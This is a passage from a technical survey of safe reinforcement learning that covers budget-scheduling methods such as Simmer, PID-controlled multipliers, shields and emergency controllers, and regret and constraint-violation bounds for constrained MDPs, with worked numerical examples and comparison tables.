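An agent that doesn't know the costs at the start must incur some of them to learn where they arise. For example, a robot has to enter a hazard zone to learn that time there incurs a cost. A safe final policy therefore doesn't show that training was safe. An agent that avoided everything unfamiliar would incur no cost, but it might never reach the goal. Violations during training are harmless in a simulator but can cause harm on a real machine. Sootla and colleagues consider them nearly impossible to avoid completely without prior knowledge of the environment, and try to reduce their number.

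### Starting with a small budget

The Simmer method first trains with a small budget and then raises it towards the target. As in Sauté RL, the policy receives the remaining budget as an input, so changing the budget only changes the input's starting value. If the budget rises from 10 to 15, a robot that uses 5 units early in a run has 10 left, an amount it has already trained with.

Sootla and colleagues start with a small budget because they observed that smaller budgets led to smaller bursts of cost. They suggest that a policy under a strict budget quickly learns which actions are extremely unsafe, but they do not prove this. The user lists the budgets in advance, and the task must be solvable with each of them, so a budget of 5 is useless if every route to the goal incurs a cost of at least 8.

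A fixed schedule cannot react when costs get out of hand, so Simmer has two versions that adjust the budget after each epoch, meaning a batch of runs and the policy updates based on it. The first is a feedback controller with a rising schedule of reference budgets $d_k^{\text{ref}}$. After epoch $k$, it takes three steps:

1. It computes the error $e_k=d_k^{\text{ref}}-c_k$. For an almost-sure limit, $c_k$ is the highest cost of any run in the epoch.
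2. It computes a proposed change $K_p e_k+K_i\sum_i e_i$, where the sum covers recent epochs and $K_p$ and $K_i$ are fixed gains.
3. It cuts the change to a maximum size and adds it to the budget.

Suppose $K_p=0.2$, $K_i=0.1$, the maximum change is 1 and the budget has reached 15.

| Epoch | Budget | Reference | Highest cost | Error | Sum of errors | Proposed change | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
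| 1 | 15 | 15 | 23 | −8 | −8 | −2.4 | −1 |
| 2 | 14 | 16 | 12 | 4 | −4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 14.4 | 17 | 11 | 6 | 2 | 1.4 | 1 |

In the second epoch, the current error alone would raise the budget by 0.8, but the earlier excess cost halves the increase to 0.4. The fourth epoch starts with a budget of 15.4.

If overspending lasts for many epochs, the sum can become so negative that the budget keeps falling long after costs have recovered, a problem control engineers call wind-up. The full version of the controller counteracts this by adding back a fraction of the amount the cut removed. In the example, the cut removed 1.4 from the first change, so a fraction of 0.1 would increase the second change from 0.4 to 0.54. The full version can also smooth the errors over time, but with heavy smoothing the controller did not respond to isolated violations, and they kept occurring.

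The second version uses Q-learning to choose the budget. Its states are the budgets on the list, and its actions are to move down one place, stay or move up one place. The reward depends on how the observed cost compares with the budget:

| Observed cost | Lower the budget | Keep it | Raise it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above the budget by more than a margin | 2 | −1 | −1 |
| Within the margin | −1 | 1 | 1 |
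| Below the budget by more than the margin | −1 | 1 | 2 |

After each epoch, the algorithm moves the value of the latest action a small fraction of the way towards the action's reward plus the highest action value at the new budget. If that fraction is 0.05 and all values start at zero, a reward of 2 for lowering the budget raises that action's value to 0.1. The algorithm then takes the action with the highest value 95 per cent of the time and a random one otherwise. Unlike the controller, it does not require advance information about when the budget should rise.

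### The experiments with Simmer

The first test compared two versions of Simmer with a baseline, PPO with Sauté RL, on the pendulum task with an almost-sure limit. Both versions broke the limit often at first, but after that far fewer runs broke it than with the baseline. The version that used a controller did better than the one that used Q-learning, although it also had more prior information.

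Sootla and colleagues then tested limits on average cost. On the same pendulum, Lagrangian PPO had trouble converging. When it received the remaining budget as an extra input, its average cost almost never exceeded the limit, which left little for a budget schedule to improve. In another task, where a large fixed hazard lay between a robot and its goal, the extra input made training steadier and the policies safer. This was true even with the PID method of Stooke and colleagues, which adds two terms to the usual multiplier update. Each comparison used three random seeds, and the pendulum test used default settings, so better tuning might have helped the plain Lagrangian method.

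The largest test covered six Safety Gym tasks with five seeds each. The schedule raised the budget from 10 to 25 in steps of 5, with 200 epochs at each level. The table compares the PID method with and without Simmer. The last two columns show the average cost per step over all of training, scaled to a run of 1,000 steps.

| Task | Final return, PID | Final return, Simmer | Final cost, PID | Final cost, Simmer | Training cost, PID | Training cost, Simmer |
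|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point, goal | 26.2 | 25.2 | 25.6 | 24.6 | 25.1 | 17.7 |
| Point, button | 10.5 | 10.4 | 24.0 | 24.4 | 25.6 | 18.3 |
| Point, push | 10.5 | 10.3 | 23.6 | 25.9 | 22.8 | 17.7 |
| Car, goal | 27.5 | 24.0 | 22.7 | 25.3 | 25.5 | 17.8 |
| Car, button | 1.1 | 1.9 | 25.0 | 26.0 | 25.5 | 18.1 |
| Car, push | 6.7 | 8.0 | 19.4 | 17.6 | 20.1 | 14.4 |

Simmer reduced the training cost by 22 to 30 per cent compared with the PID method. Most of this reduction follows from the schedule. Its budgets of 10, 15, 20 and 25 average 17.5, which is close to the training cost on five of the six tasks, while the PID method trained at a budget of 25 throughout. The agents seem to have incurred roughly the cost that each stage allowed. The result therefore shows that an agent can learn these tasks with a smaller budget, but not that it exceeds its current budget less often. The final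 policies were no safer, since Simmer's final cost was higher on four of the six tasks, though by less than the variation in the measurements. The schedule was also not the only difference between the methods, because the Simmer agents received the budget as an input and used a different controller gain on three tasks.

Simmer lowers the cost per step but lengthens training. An epoch in these tests has 53,248 steps, so an agent takes about 32 million steps before it first trains at the target budget. If it uses its whole allowance, it incurs about 480,000 units of cost over those steps. Ordinary training at 25 units per run would incur only 250,000 in 10 million steps. If ordinary training produces an acceptable policy within those 10 million steps, Simmer incurs more cost in total.

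A smaller starting budget reduced the initial burst of violations but did not eliminate it. Sootla and colleagues see no way to eliminate it without further assumptions about the environment.

The OmniSafe software library's benchmark page, *On-Policy Algorithms*, lists results for Simmer with PPO and TRPO after 10 million steps at a cost limit of 25. On six speed-limit tasks, every mean cost was between 0 and 17.1. On eight navigation tasks, 6 of the 16 mean costs exceeded the limit, and PPO with Simmer reached 52.3 on the harder car-and-buttons task. These figures describe final policies, so they do not show how many violations occurred during training. The page also lists much higher returns for Sauté RL on the goal tasks than the paper by Ji and colleagues. With TRPO, the point robot's return was 16.2 instead of 1.0, but its mean cost was 29.9.

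### Why the budget can help with average limits

Sootla and colleagues argue that the optimal policy must depend on the remaining budget, even when the limit applies to the average. This claim is too strong, because a memoryless policy is enough under the conditions of the classical theorem.

The improvement in training still needs an explanation. Sootla and colleagues suggest that an ordinary algorithm finds out about a violation only after the run, whereas the budget variable shows at every step how close the agent is to one. But the Lagrangian method already charges for each cost as it arises. There are at least three other possible explanations:

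- In a run of fixed length, the best action can depend on the time left. If the policy has no clock, the falling budget can serve as a rough one. This may matter on the pendulum, where all runs start from nearly the same position.
- Safety Gym robots sense their surroundings only coarsely, so what they observe is not the full state that the theorem requires. Past cost may supply some of the missing information.
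- A policy that sees its budget can be more careful in runs that began badly. Costs then vary less between runs, and the multiplier update becomes less noisy. With 53 runs per epoch, reducing the standard deviation of a run's cost from 30 to 10 reduces the standard error of the average from about 4.1 to 1.4.

The experiments do not separate these effects. Giving the policy a clock instead of a budget would test the first.

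There is also a theoretical reason why memory can help an agent learn a policy that does not need it. In *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation*, Yu, Bae and Lee (2026) compare their learner with the best memoryless policy but add the accumulated violation to the learner's state. In a primal-dual method, every change in the multiplier changes the reward, so the value estimates must change too. Yu, Bae and Lee instead make the penalty a fixed function of the accumulated violation, so the reward on the augmented state never changes. The accumulated violation follows a known rule, so the agent has to learn only the original transition probabilities. This approach gives better guarantees than earlier computationally efficient methods for the same class of problems.

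### What prior knowledge can guarantee

Other methods reduce violations by reacting faster or by using more prior knowledge. The table compares their requirements and guarantees.

| Method | Needed in advance | Guarantee during training |
|---|---|---|
| Simmer | A list of budgets at which the task is solvable | None |
| PID-controlled multiplier | A cost limit and suitable gains | None |
| Safe starting policy | A policy known to meet the limit | Expected cost within the limit, if cost estimates for new policies are reliable |
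| Cost critic | Little, but the critic must become accurate | Expected cost within the limit, plus an allowance for the critic's error |
| Safety layer | A model of how actions affect danger at the next step | A safe next step, if the model is right and a safe action exists |
| Teacher with resets | A region surrounding the danger, and a way to move the agent out of it | No entry into danger, if every reset comes in time |

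**PID-controlled multipliers.** Let $\Delta$ be the latest average cost minus the limit. Stooke and colleagues set the multiplier to

$$\lambda=\max\big(0,\ K_P\Delta+K_I I+K_D\,\partial\big),$$

where $I$ is the accumulated excess, which cannot fall below zero, and $\partial$ is the latest increase in cost, or zero if the cost fell. Suppose the limit is 25, the cost rises from 5 to 20, and $K_P=K_D=0.01$. The cost is still under the limit, so the usual rule would leave the multiplier at zero. The new rule gives $-0.05+0.15=0.1$, and the agent starts paying for cost before it breaks the limit.

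Stooke and colleagues measured safety by summing the amounts by which average cost exceeded the limit during training. In four Safety Gym tasks, with robots ranging from a simple point to a four-legged machine with 12 joints, the term that responds to the present excess reduced this sum over a wide range of settings. A very high $K_I$ also removed the oscillations, but the multiplier then swung between extremes and returns fell. In a further test, the term that responds to rising cost kept the cost from overshooting the limit. A violation can still occur before the controller receives any signal of it.

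**Safe starting policies.** Suppose a known policy has an average cost of 10, the limit on average cost is 25, and no policy can exceed a cost of 100. If a robot tries an untested policy with probability $\tfrac16$ on each run and otherwise uses the known one, its expected cost is at most $\tfrac56\times10+\tfrac16\times100=25$. It can therefore explore from the beginning without breaking the average limit, although the cost of a single run may still reach 100. As its cost estimates improve, it can try new policies more often.

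Barrier methods need to start from a safe policy for a different reason. They add a term such as $\mu\log(d-J_C)$ to the objective, with $\mu>0$, which falls without bound as the average cost $J_C$ approaches the limit $d$. The term is undefined for a policy that already exceeds the limit. Stooke and colleagues point out that a randomly initialised agent may exceed it, and that noisy cost estimates cause a similar problem. *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025) modifies PPO so that successive policies stay close to the central path, which barrier methods follow through the permitted region to the optimum. It reports better performance and tighter control of the constraint than existing methods that learn only from fresh data.

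*State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (2023) limits the cost in individual states after every update. Its theory guarantees this only in expectation, so violations remain possible even after training.

**Cost critics.** A cost critic is a network that estimates the future cost of an action. A conservative critic is designed to overestimate this cost, and the agent redraws its action until the estimate is low enough. *ProSh* (Hamel-de le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2026) combines a critic with a state augmented by a risk budget, which is the expected cost that the agent may still incur. The critic estimates the lowest expected cost achievable after each action. If the average estimate over the policy's proposed actions exceeds the risk budget, a shield mixes in the action with the lowest estimate.

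Suppose the risk budget is 10, the policy proposes a shortcut that needs 16, and the safest action needs 4. The shield chooses each action with probability one half, because $\tfrac12\times16+\tfrac12\times4=10$. If the risk budget is below 4, the robot always takes the safest action.

With a starting risk budget $x_0$, Hamel-de le Court and colleagues prove that the expected cost at any point in training is at most

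$$x_0+\frac{2\Delta_b}{1-\gamma_c},$$

where $\Delta_b$ is the critic's largest error over all states and actions. With $\gamma_c=0.99$, an error of only 0.1 adds 20 to the bound, which nearly doubles a budget of 25. The guarantee is therefore weakest at the start of training, when the critic knows least. It also concerns expected cost, so it does not limit each run. In tests on a running robot and a point robot moving in a circle, ProSh kept costs low throughout a million training steps. Of the five other algorithms, only PPO with Sauté RL was comparably safe, and it earned less reward.

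**Safety layers.** A safety layer changes an action after the policy has chosen it. Suppose a model predicts that the danger level at the next step will be $0.8+0.5a$ for action $a$, and the limit is 1. If the policy chooses $a=1$, the predicted level is 1.3, so the layer reduces the action to 0.4, the closest value that meets the limit. Looking one step ahead may not be enough, because a fast car near a wall may have no safe action left. If the agent knows all the safety-relevant transition probabilities in a finite model, a shield can rule out such states in advance, so training causes no violations.

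Sootla and colleagues describe a 2020 method by Turchetta and colleagues in which a teacher supervises a learning agent, the student. The teacher chooses a region that contains all the dangerous states. When the student enters the region, the teacher moves it elsewhere, and the student earns no reward for that step. The student has one limit on visits to dangerous states and another on visits to the region. If the two limits add up to no more than the original limit on danger, every policy that meets them also meets the original limit without the teacher. The region must be wide enough that the student cannot reach a dangerous state from outside it in one step.

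The teacher learns from earlier students when to switch to a different region or type of reset. Sootla and colleagues recommend this approach when experience from another task carries over, and Simmer when little is known about a new task. They add that Simmer could also use resets.

Even a simple reset can be effective. OmniSafe includes versions of PPO and TRPO that end a run early to avoid further cost. On the four button tasks, they had mean costs of 24.3 to 25 and returns of 4.3 to 9.5, while every Simmer return was negative. An engineer can use this method only if the machine can stop safely at any moment.

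### Adaptive penalties and emergency actions

Two other methods build safety into the objective. In *CCPO*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2023) add a safety variable to the state, as Sauté RL does, but adapt the size of the penalty during training. They also make the objective more conservative, so that the agent concentrates on meeting the constraint early. They prove that the algorithm converges and report that, in tasks with one or several constraints, it converges faster than existing methods and earns almost the same reward. Faster convergence can mean fewer violations in total, but a convergence proof does not limit the number of violations during training.

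Lin, Moothedath and Borkar (2026), in *Safety-Focused Reinforcement Learning Using Risk-Sensitive Coupled Control*, divide each decision between two controllers. A regular controller pursues the task, and an emergency controller tries to keep the system within a known set of safe states. The emergency controller maximises the long-run survival rate

$$\Lambda=\lim_{n\to\infty}\Pr(\text{safe for }n\text{ steps})^{1/n}.$$

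At a rate of 0.99, only about 37 per cent of runs are still safe after 100 steps. The probability of surviving $n$ steps is the average of an exponential of a sum, as in entropic risk, so a risk-sensitive version of Q-learning can maximise the rate. An unsafe transition contributes zero to the learned value, so nobody has to choose a penalty. The emergency controller also assumes the worst possible regular action, so its protection does not depend on the other controller choosing good actions.

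The regular controller learns more slowly and uses transition probabilities that give more weight to states from which the system is likely to survive. Lin and colleagues prove that, under some technical conditions, the emergency values converge if the agent keeps trying every combination of actions in every safe state. If every safe state also has an emergency action that prevents an unsafe transition whatever the regular controller does, the limiting policy stays safe with probability one. The guarantee does not cover exploration during training or policies learned after a finite amount of training.

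The experiments used a five-by-five grid with three dangerous cells and a simplified car task with 169 safe states, with 100 random seeds for each. In both, the emergency controller could turn on a shield that blocked any move into danger. On the grid, the shield also reduced the probability of moving in the intended direction from 0.7 to 0.6. After 150,000 training steps on the grid and 300,000 on the car task, the final policies had a violation probability of zero over 60 decisions. Two earlier methods with the same available actions had high violation probabilities and reached the goal less often.

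The tests show that the algorithm can learn when to use a reliable shield, but someone has to build the shield first. Lin and colleagues turned off exploration for the evaluation and did not count violations during training. While the agent was learning, it chose its emergency action at random 10 per cent of the time, so the shield was off in at least 5 per cent of steps on average. On the grid, an agent heading straight for a dangerous cell would therefore have at least a 3.5 per cent chance per step of entering it, however well it had learned to use the shield.

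## Bounds on lost reward and accumulated violation during learning

An agent that learns on a real machine loses reward and breaks limits before it finds a good policy. Learning theory adds up both losses. Suppose the agent follows policy $\pi_k$ in run $k$, and $\pi^*$ is the best policy within the limit. After $K$ runs, the regret and the cumulative violation are

$$\mathrm{Regret}(K)=\sum_{k=1}^K\big(J_R(\pi^*)-J_R(\pi_k)\big),\qquad \mathrm{Violation}(K)=\sum_{k=1}^K\big(J_C(\pi_k)-d\big).$$

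Theorists usually give only the order of growth of these totals, leaving out constant factors and logarithms. If a total is of order $K^p$ with $p$ below 1, its average per run is of order $K^{p-1}$ and shrinks towards zero as $K$ grows. Cutting that average tenfold takes $10^{1/(1-p)}$ times as many runs, or 100 times under a bound of order $\sqrt K$.

### What a signed total hides

The sums above are signed, so a careful run can cancel a harmful one. If four steps have costs 2, 0, 2 and 0 and the limit is 1 per step, the excesses are 1, −1, 1 and −1, and the signed violation is 0. Replacing each term $x$ in the sums with its positive part $(x)_+$ prevents this cancellation and gives a violation of 2 in this example.

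At the fork, the moving multiplier makes the robot alternate between the short way (return 10, cost 50) and the detour (return 4, cost 0), while the best policy within the budget has a return of 7. Over 1,000 runs, the signed regret and signed violation both total zero, just as they would if the robot had followed the best policy throughout. If negative terms are not allowed to cancel positive ones, the regret is 1,500 and the violation is 12,500, and both grow in proportion to the number of runs.

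Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024), in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, attribute the signed bounds of ordinary primal-dual methods to this oscillation. In their example, an autonomous vehicle cannot make up for a crash by driving too carefully afterwards. The long-run guarantee for A-CRL is also signed.

Their remedy adds two terms to the Lagrangian:

$$L_\tau(\pi,\lambda)=L(\pi,\lambda)+\tau\Big(\mathcal H(\pi)+\tfrac12\lambda^2\Big),$$

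where $\mathcal H(\pi)$ is the entropy of the policy, a measure of how random its actions are. The policy maximises this expression and the multiplier minimises it, so the first new term favours randomness and the second pulls the multiplier towards zero. Together they leave a single solution, and the updates settle near it. At the fork with $\tau=0.1$, the robot takes the short way with probability 0.50024 at a multiplier of about 0.12. Its average cost is 25.012, so it exceeds the budget by $\tau\lambda$. A smaller $\tau$ reduces this excess but slows the convergence.

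With this method, Müller and colleagues proved the first bounds without cancellation for a computationally efficient primal-dual algorithm in an unknown environment. However, the totals grow very fast. *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (Zuo, Wang and He, 2026) gives the rate as $K^{0.93}$. At that rate, cutting the average tenfold takes about 200 trillion times as many runs. Another 2024 method, by Kitamura and colleagues, has a rate of $K^{6/7}$, so the same cut takes ten million times as many.

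Zuo and colleagues tighten the limit by a safety margin that shrinks as the agent learns. Earlier methods with margins kept the signed violation constant, but their margins only had to cover the total error. Without cancellation, the margin has to cover the error in each run, so it must shrink no faster than the error. The resulting algorithm has regret of order $K^{5/6}$ and a total violation that is constant up to logarithmic factors. It does not need a known safe policy, but it does need to know by how much some policy satisfies the constraints.

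Other algorithms, including the one in *An Optimistic Algorithm for online CMDPS with Anytime Adversarial Constraints* (2025), achieve order $\sqrt K$ for both lost reward and accumulated violation without cancellation. According to Zuo and colleagues, these algorithms' convergence guarantees cover the average of the policies, not the last one.

Strong duality limits how much regret can cancel. A policy can earn more than $\pi^*$ only by exceeding the budget, and it gains at most $\lambda^*$ per unit of excess. At the fork, $\lambda^*=0.12$, so an excess of 25 can add at most 3 units of reward, which is the amount the short way earns above 7. *Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection* (2026) applies this argument to an agent that chooses a controller in each of $T$ rounds. It bounds lost reward and accumulated violation, each summed without cancellation, at order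 $\sqrt T$.

### Learning under a limit on entropic risk

All these results concern limits on average cost. Ghosh and Moharrami (2025), in *Online Learning in Risk Sensitive constrained MDP*, proved the first regret and violation bounds for a limit on risk. Their agent maximises its average return over runs of $H$ steps, subject to a limit $\mathrm{Ent}_\beta(C)\le d$ on the entropic risk of the total cost. They write the limit as a minimum for a utility between 0 and 1 per step, which is equivalent when each step's cost is 1 minus its utility. They measure violation by the signed sum of $\mathrm{Ent}_\beta(C)-d$ over the runs.

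Their example, restated in terms of costs, shows that the best policy may need memory. A run passes through one of two rooms with equal probability. In the first room the agent earns 1 at a cost of 1, and in the second it earns nothing at no cost. Both rooms lead to the same final state, where the agent chooses between these two outcomes. The entropic risk must be at most 1.

An agent that remembers its room can choose to take the final reward only after the second room. Every run then earns 1 and costs 1, so the risk is 1. A memoryless agent takes the final reward with a fixed probability $p$, so its average return and cost are both $0.5+p$. To earn 1 on average it needs $p=0.5$, but its total cost then ranges from 0 to 2, and any variation raises the entropic risk above the mean. With $\beta=1$ the risk is 1.24, and the best memoryless policy within the limit earns 0.77.

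The usual primal-dual method is also hard to apply, because the average return and the logarithm in the entropic risk do not combine into one Bellman equation. Ghosh and Moharrami therefore use the OCE formula and add a budget variable to the state. This is the threshold variable from the CVaR construction, except that a run now incurs a final penalty of $(e^{-\beta z}-1)/\beta$ if the variable ends at $z$. For a fixed starting threshold and multiplier, the problem is again an ordinary MDP.

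Before each run, the algorithm estimates the transition probabilities from past visits and calculates values for a grid of thresholds, with a bonus for actions the agent has rarely tried. It then picks the best actions and starting threshold for the current multiplier. Finally, it raises the multiplier, up to a maximum of $K^{1/4}$, if the estimated risk is above the limit, and lowers it otherwise.

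The cap matters because strong duality may fail for risk limits, which leaves no known bound on the multiplier. It also explains the size of the violation bound. The analysis shows that

$$\mathrm{Regret}(K)+K^{1/4}\,\mathrm{Violation}(K)$$

is at most of order $K$. The regret could be negative, but it cannot be below $-HK$, since no run earns more than $H$. Moving the regret to the other side leaves a total of order $K$, and dividing by the cap gives a violation of order $K^{3/4}$. With $S$ states, $A$ actions and probability at least $1-\delta$, the full bounds are of order

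$$\Big(G+\sqrt{H^4S^2A\log(1/\delta)}\Big)K^{3/4}\quad\text{for regret},\qquad G\sqrt{H^3S^2A\log(1/\delta)}\;K^{3/4}\quad\text{for violation},$$

where $G=(e^{\beta H}-1)/\beta$ is the largest possible final charge.

This constant grows exponentially with the length of the run. For 20 steps it is about 64 at $\beta=0.1$ and about 485 million at $\beta=1$, even though the total cost never exceeds 20. Because of the exponent on the number of runs, cutting the average violation tenfold takes 10,000 times as many runs, compared with 100 times as many under a square-root bound.

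The theorem assumes that some policy based only on the current state and threshold solves the enlarged problem. Ghosh and Moharrami leave open when this holds, but in a finite model the assumption follows from the occupancy-measure argument used for expected costs. A new policy can copy, at each step, how often the best policy with full memory chooses each action at each pair of state and threshold. It then has the same average return and the same distribution of total cost as the best policy, and therefore the same risk.

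The test used a five-by-five grid and 15,000 training runs of nine steps each. The table shows results for the average policy of the last 20 runs, converted to costs.

| Limit | Risk at $\beta=0.0001$ | Return | Risk at $\beta=0.01$ | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.8 | 6.80 | 2.80 | 6.24 | 1.95 |
| 6.4 | 6.43 | 2.24 | 6.20 | 1.90 |
| 6.1 | 6.20 | 1.88 | 6.22 | 1.92 |

The risk limit cannot explain why the return falls from 2.80 to 1.95 at the higher $\beta$ of 0.01, although Ghosh and Moharrami attribute the fall to greater risk aversion. Every route through this grid has a total cost between 5.8 and 8.3, so at $\beta=0.01$ the entropic risk exceeds the mean cost by less than 0.01. The policy that earned 2.80 would therefore come within about 0.01 of meeting the limit of 6.8 at this $\beta$ too, and following a safer policy in a few per cent of runs would close that gap. The test in effect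 compares two nearly identical limits on average cost, so it provides little evidence about learning under real risk aversion.

The theory doesn't explain the results either. For this grid, the leading factors of the violation bound come to about 800 per run, but no run can exceed its limit by more than 9. Ghosh and Moharrami list tighter bounds and a bound without cancellation as future work.

### Accumulated violation with a fixed reward

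Yu, Bae and Lee obtain square-root bounds for a different problem, a single continuing run of $T$ steps with a limit $d$ on the long-run average cost per step. Regret and violation are now sums over steps, using the rewards and costs that actually occur. Their added variable is the accumulated violation $y$, which starts at zero and follows

$$y_{t+1}=y_t+c_t-d.$$

A fixed function, the Huber potential, converts $y$ into a penalty:

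$$\Phi(y)=\begin{cases}0&\text{if }y\le0,\\ \Lambda y^2/(2W)&\text{if }0<y\le W,\\ \Lambda(y-W/2)&\text{if }y>W.\end{cases}$$

The function is zero for $y \le 0$, curves upwards between $y=0$ and $y=W$, and then rises in a straight line with slope $\Lambda$. With $\Lambda=4$ and $W=10$, it equals $0.2y^2$ from $y=0$ to $y=10$ and $4(y-5)$ after that.

| Accumulated violation | Potential | Slope | Penalty for one more unit |
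|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 5 | 2 | 2.2 |
| 10 | 20 | 4 | 4 |
| 20 | 60 | 4 | 4 |

At each step the agent receives its ordinary reward minus the increase in the potential:

$$\tilde r_t=r_t+\Phi(y_t)-\Phi(y_{t+1}).$$

An agent at $y=5$ that exceeds the limit by one unit pays 2.2, and if it then stays one unit under the limit, it gets the 2.2 back. Over the whole run, each potential cancels against the next, which leaves

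$$\sum_{t=1}^T\tilde r_t=\sum_{t=1}^T r_t-\Phi(y_{T+1}).$$

If the run ends with an accumulated violation of 20, the adjustments add up to −60 whatever happened in between. The intermediate terms would also cancel with a quadratic potential, but its slope would keep growing, so the penalty for a single step could grow with $T$, which the slope cap prevents.

The slope acts as a multiplier, since the penalty for further violations grows as violations accumulate. Unlike a multiplier update, a change in $y$ doesn't alter the reward function, so the agent can plan for the growing penalty.

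The algorithm divides the $T$ steps into blocks of $H$ steps and makes a new plan for each block, which adds regret of order $T/H$. A primal-dual method would update its multiplier once per block. Because the excess cost of a block can be as large as $H$, the standard analysis then gives an error of order $\sqrt{HT}$ from the changing multiplier. Longer blocks increase this error but reduce the $T/H$ term. The best block length is $T^{1/3}$ steps, which gives a bound of order $T^{2/3}$, the rate that Yu, Baek and Lee had proved for a primal-dual method. A fixed reward removes the error from the multiplier, so blocks of $\sqrt T$ steps give a bound of order $\sqrt T$. For a million steps, $\sqrt T$ is 1,000 and $T^{2/3}$ is 10,000.

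At the start of each block, the algorithm plans backwards over all pairs of state and accumulated violation $y$, adding a bonus for rarely tried actions. It also limits the difference between the values of different states at the same $y$, so that estimation errors do not grow with the length of the block. It then follows the plan and carries $y$ over to the next block.

The analysis of this procedure shows that $\mathrm{Regret}(T)+\Phi(y)$ is at most of order $\sqrt T$, where $y$ is the final accumulated violation. Since the potential $\Phi$ is never negative, the regret has the same bound. The bound on violation needs strong duality, which implies that the regret is at least $-\lambda^*y$, up to a term of order $\sqrt T$. Combining this lower bound with the first bound shows that $\Phi(y)-\lambda^*y$ is also at most of order $\sqrt T$.

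Yu, Bae and Lee set the slope cap to $2/\xi$, where $\xi$ is the margin in the Slater condition. The correct multiplier $\lambda^*$ is at most $1/\xi$, so the potential eventually rises at least twice as fast as $\lambda^*y$. In the example, a cap of 4 means the margin is 0.5 and $\lambda^*$ is at most 2. Above $y=10$, the potential then exceeds $\lambda^*y$ by at least $4(y-5)-2y=2y-20$. If the analysis limits this difference to 100, the accumulated violation is at most 60. Ghosh and Moharrami did not have strong duality, so they could not use this step and had to allow for a regret as low as $-HK$.

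Both bounds hold with high probability and also grow with $S^2A$. Apart from logarithms, no algorithm can improve on $\sqrt T$ for both totals. The result has several conditions:

- The model has finitely many states and actions, and the agent can reach every state that matters in the long run from any other.
- The agent knows the reward and cost of every action in every state, and only the transition probabilities are unknown.
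- The agent knows the Slater margin.
- Some memoryless policy is optimal, with the same average reward and cost from every starting state. The algorithm also needs to know how much that policy's long-run prospects differ between states.

Computing time is of order $S^2A\,T^{5/2}$, so a run ten times as long takes about 316 times as much time to compute. Most of the growth comes from the grid for $y$, which has about $4T^{3/2}$ levels. Earlier algorithms for this class of models either had weaker bounds or required solving a non-convex problem with no known efficient method.

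The method relies on the violation bound being signed, which lets costs below the limit offset costs above it. Because the potential is flat below zero, an agent that has built up a credit of 500 can exceed the limit by a total of 500 units before it incurs any penalty. In A-CRL, the multiplier stops at zero, so most of such a credit is lost. Using earlier credit to offset later violations may be acceptable for average power use but may not be for exposure to a hazard.

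In their main test, Yu, Bae and Lee used a chain of eight states with two actions and ran each algorithm for 32,000 steps, ten times. Their algorithm had lower regret and lower violation than the earlier primal-dual method. Another algorithm had negative regret because it broke the limit, and its violation grew in proportion to the number of steps. Yu, Bae and Lee also multiplied the exploration bonuses by factors from 0.1 to 10. Each competing algorithm failed at some factor, while theirs kept regret and violation growing slowly at every factor up to 1.

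The comparison favours methods that can use detailed prior knowledge. Yu, Bae and Lee used the true model, which a learning agent would not have, to calculate the Slater margin and the differences between states. They also left constants and logarithms out of the bonuses, so the theorem does not strictly cover the version they ran.

### How much data risk measures need

A risk-sensitive objective makes learning slower even without a constraint. For the CVaR of a run's total reward, *Near-Minimax-Optimal Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with CVaR* proves a regret bound of order $\sqrt{SAK}/\alpha$, with returns scaled between 0 and 1. The agent chooses actions based on the state and a threshold, as in Bäuerle and Ott's construction. If every policy's returns have a continuous distribution with density above some positive level, the bound improves to $\sqrt{SAK/\alpha}$, which matches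 the paper's lower bound for any algorithm.

At $\alpha=0.05$, the agent needs 20 times as many runs as for the average return under the better bound, and 400 times as many under the general bound. The lower bound comes from pairs of actions that are hard to tell apart. Suppose one action leads to a loss of 1 with probability 0.05 and another leads to the same loss with probability 0.04. Their CVaRs at $\alpha=0.05$ are 1 and 0.8, a large difference, but an agent needs on the order of 500 trials to detect that the probabilities differ.

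Mortensen and Talebi study nested risk instead, where the agent applies an OCE again at every step. They do not measure losses during learning. Their agent has a simulator that returns a random next state for any state and action, and they count the samples it needs to find a policy within $\epsilon$ of the best. For a discount factor $\gamma$ and rewards between 0 and 1, the number is at most of order

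$$\frac{SA}{\epsilon^2(1-\gamma)^4}\,g\Big(\frac1{1-\gamma}\Big)^2,$$

where $g$ is the function that defines the OCE for costs. For CVaR, $g(t)=t/\alpha$ on losses, so the number grows as $1/\alpha^2$. A lower bound shows that this dependence on $\alpha$ is unavoidable for nested CVaR, although an analysis specific to CVaR has a better dependence on the discount factor.

For entropic risk, the same formula contains the square of the constant from Ghosh and Moharrami's bounds, with $1/(1-\gamma)$ in place of the number of steps. At $\gamma=0.95$, the constant before squaring is again about 64 for $\beta=0.1$ and 485 million for $\beta=1$. The full theorem also contains a logarithm, which adds a factor of about $\beta/(1-\gamma)$ for entropic risk.

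For some risk measures, no fixed number of samples guarantees a good policy in every model. Mortensen and Talebi prove that this is true whenever $g$ becomes infinite for large enough losses, unless the measure reduces to the mean. The worst possible outcome is one such measure. An action that never fails and one that fails once in a billion trials have very different worst outcomes, but a million samples will almost certainly look the same for both. They add that the argument extends to total risk. It therefore also applies to almost-sure constraints, which limit the worst possible total cost. To guarantee that such a constraint holds, an agent needs prior knowledge about which transitions are possible.

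The table sets the main results side by side. Constants and logarithms are left out, and "strict" marks a count without cancellation.

| Result | Setting | Main assumptions | Reward bound | Violation bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and colleagues | $K$ runs, limits on average cost | Finite model, Slater condition | $K^{0.93}$, strict | $K^{0.93}$, strict |
| Zuo and colleagues | $K$ runs, limits on average cost | Finite model, known Slater margin | $K^{5/6}$, strict | Nearly constant, strict |
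| Ghosh and Moharrami | $K$ runs, limit on total entropic risk | Finite model, known costs, optimal policy on the augmented state | $K^{3/4}$, signed | $K^{3/4}$, signed |
| Yu, Bae and Lee | One run of $T$ steps, limit on long-run average cost | Finite model, known rewards, costs and Slater margin | $\sqrt T$, signed | $\sqrt T$, signed |
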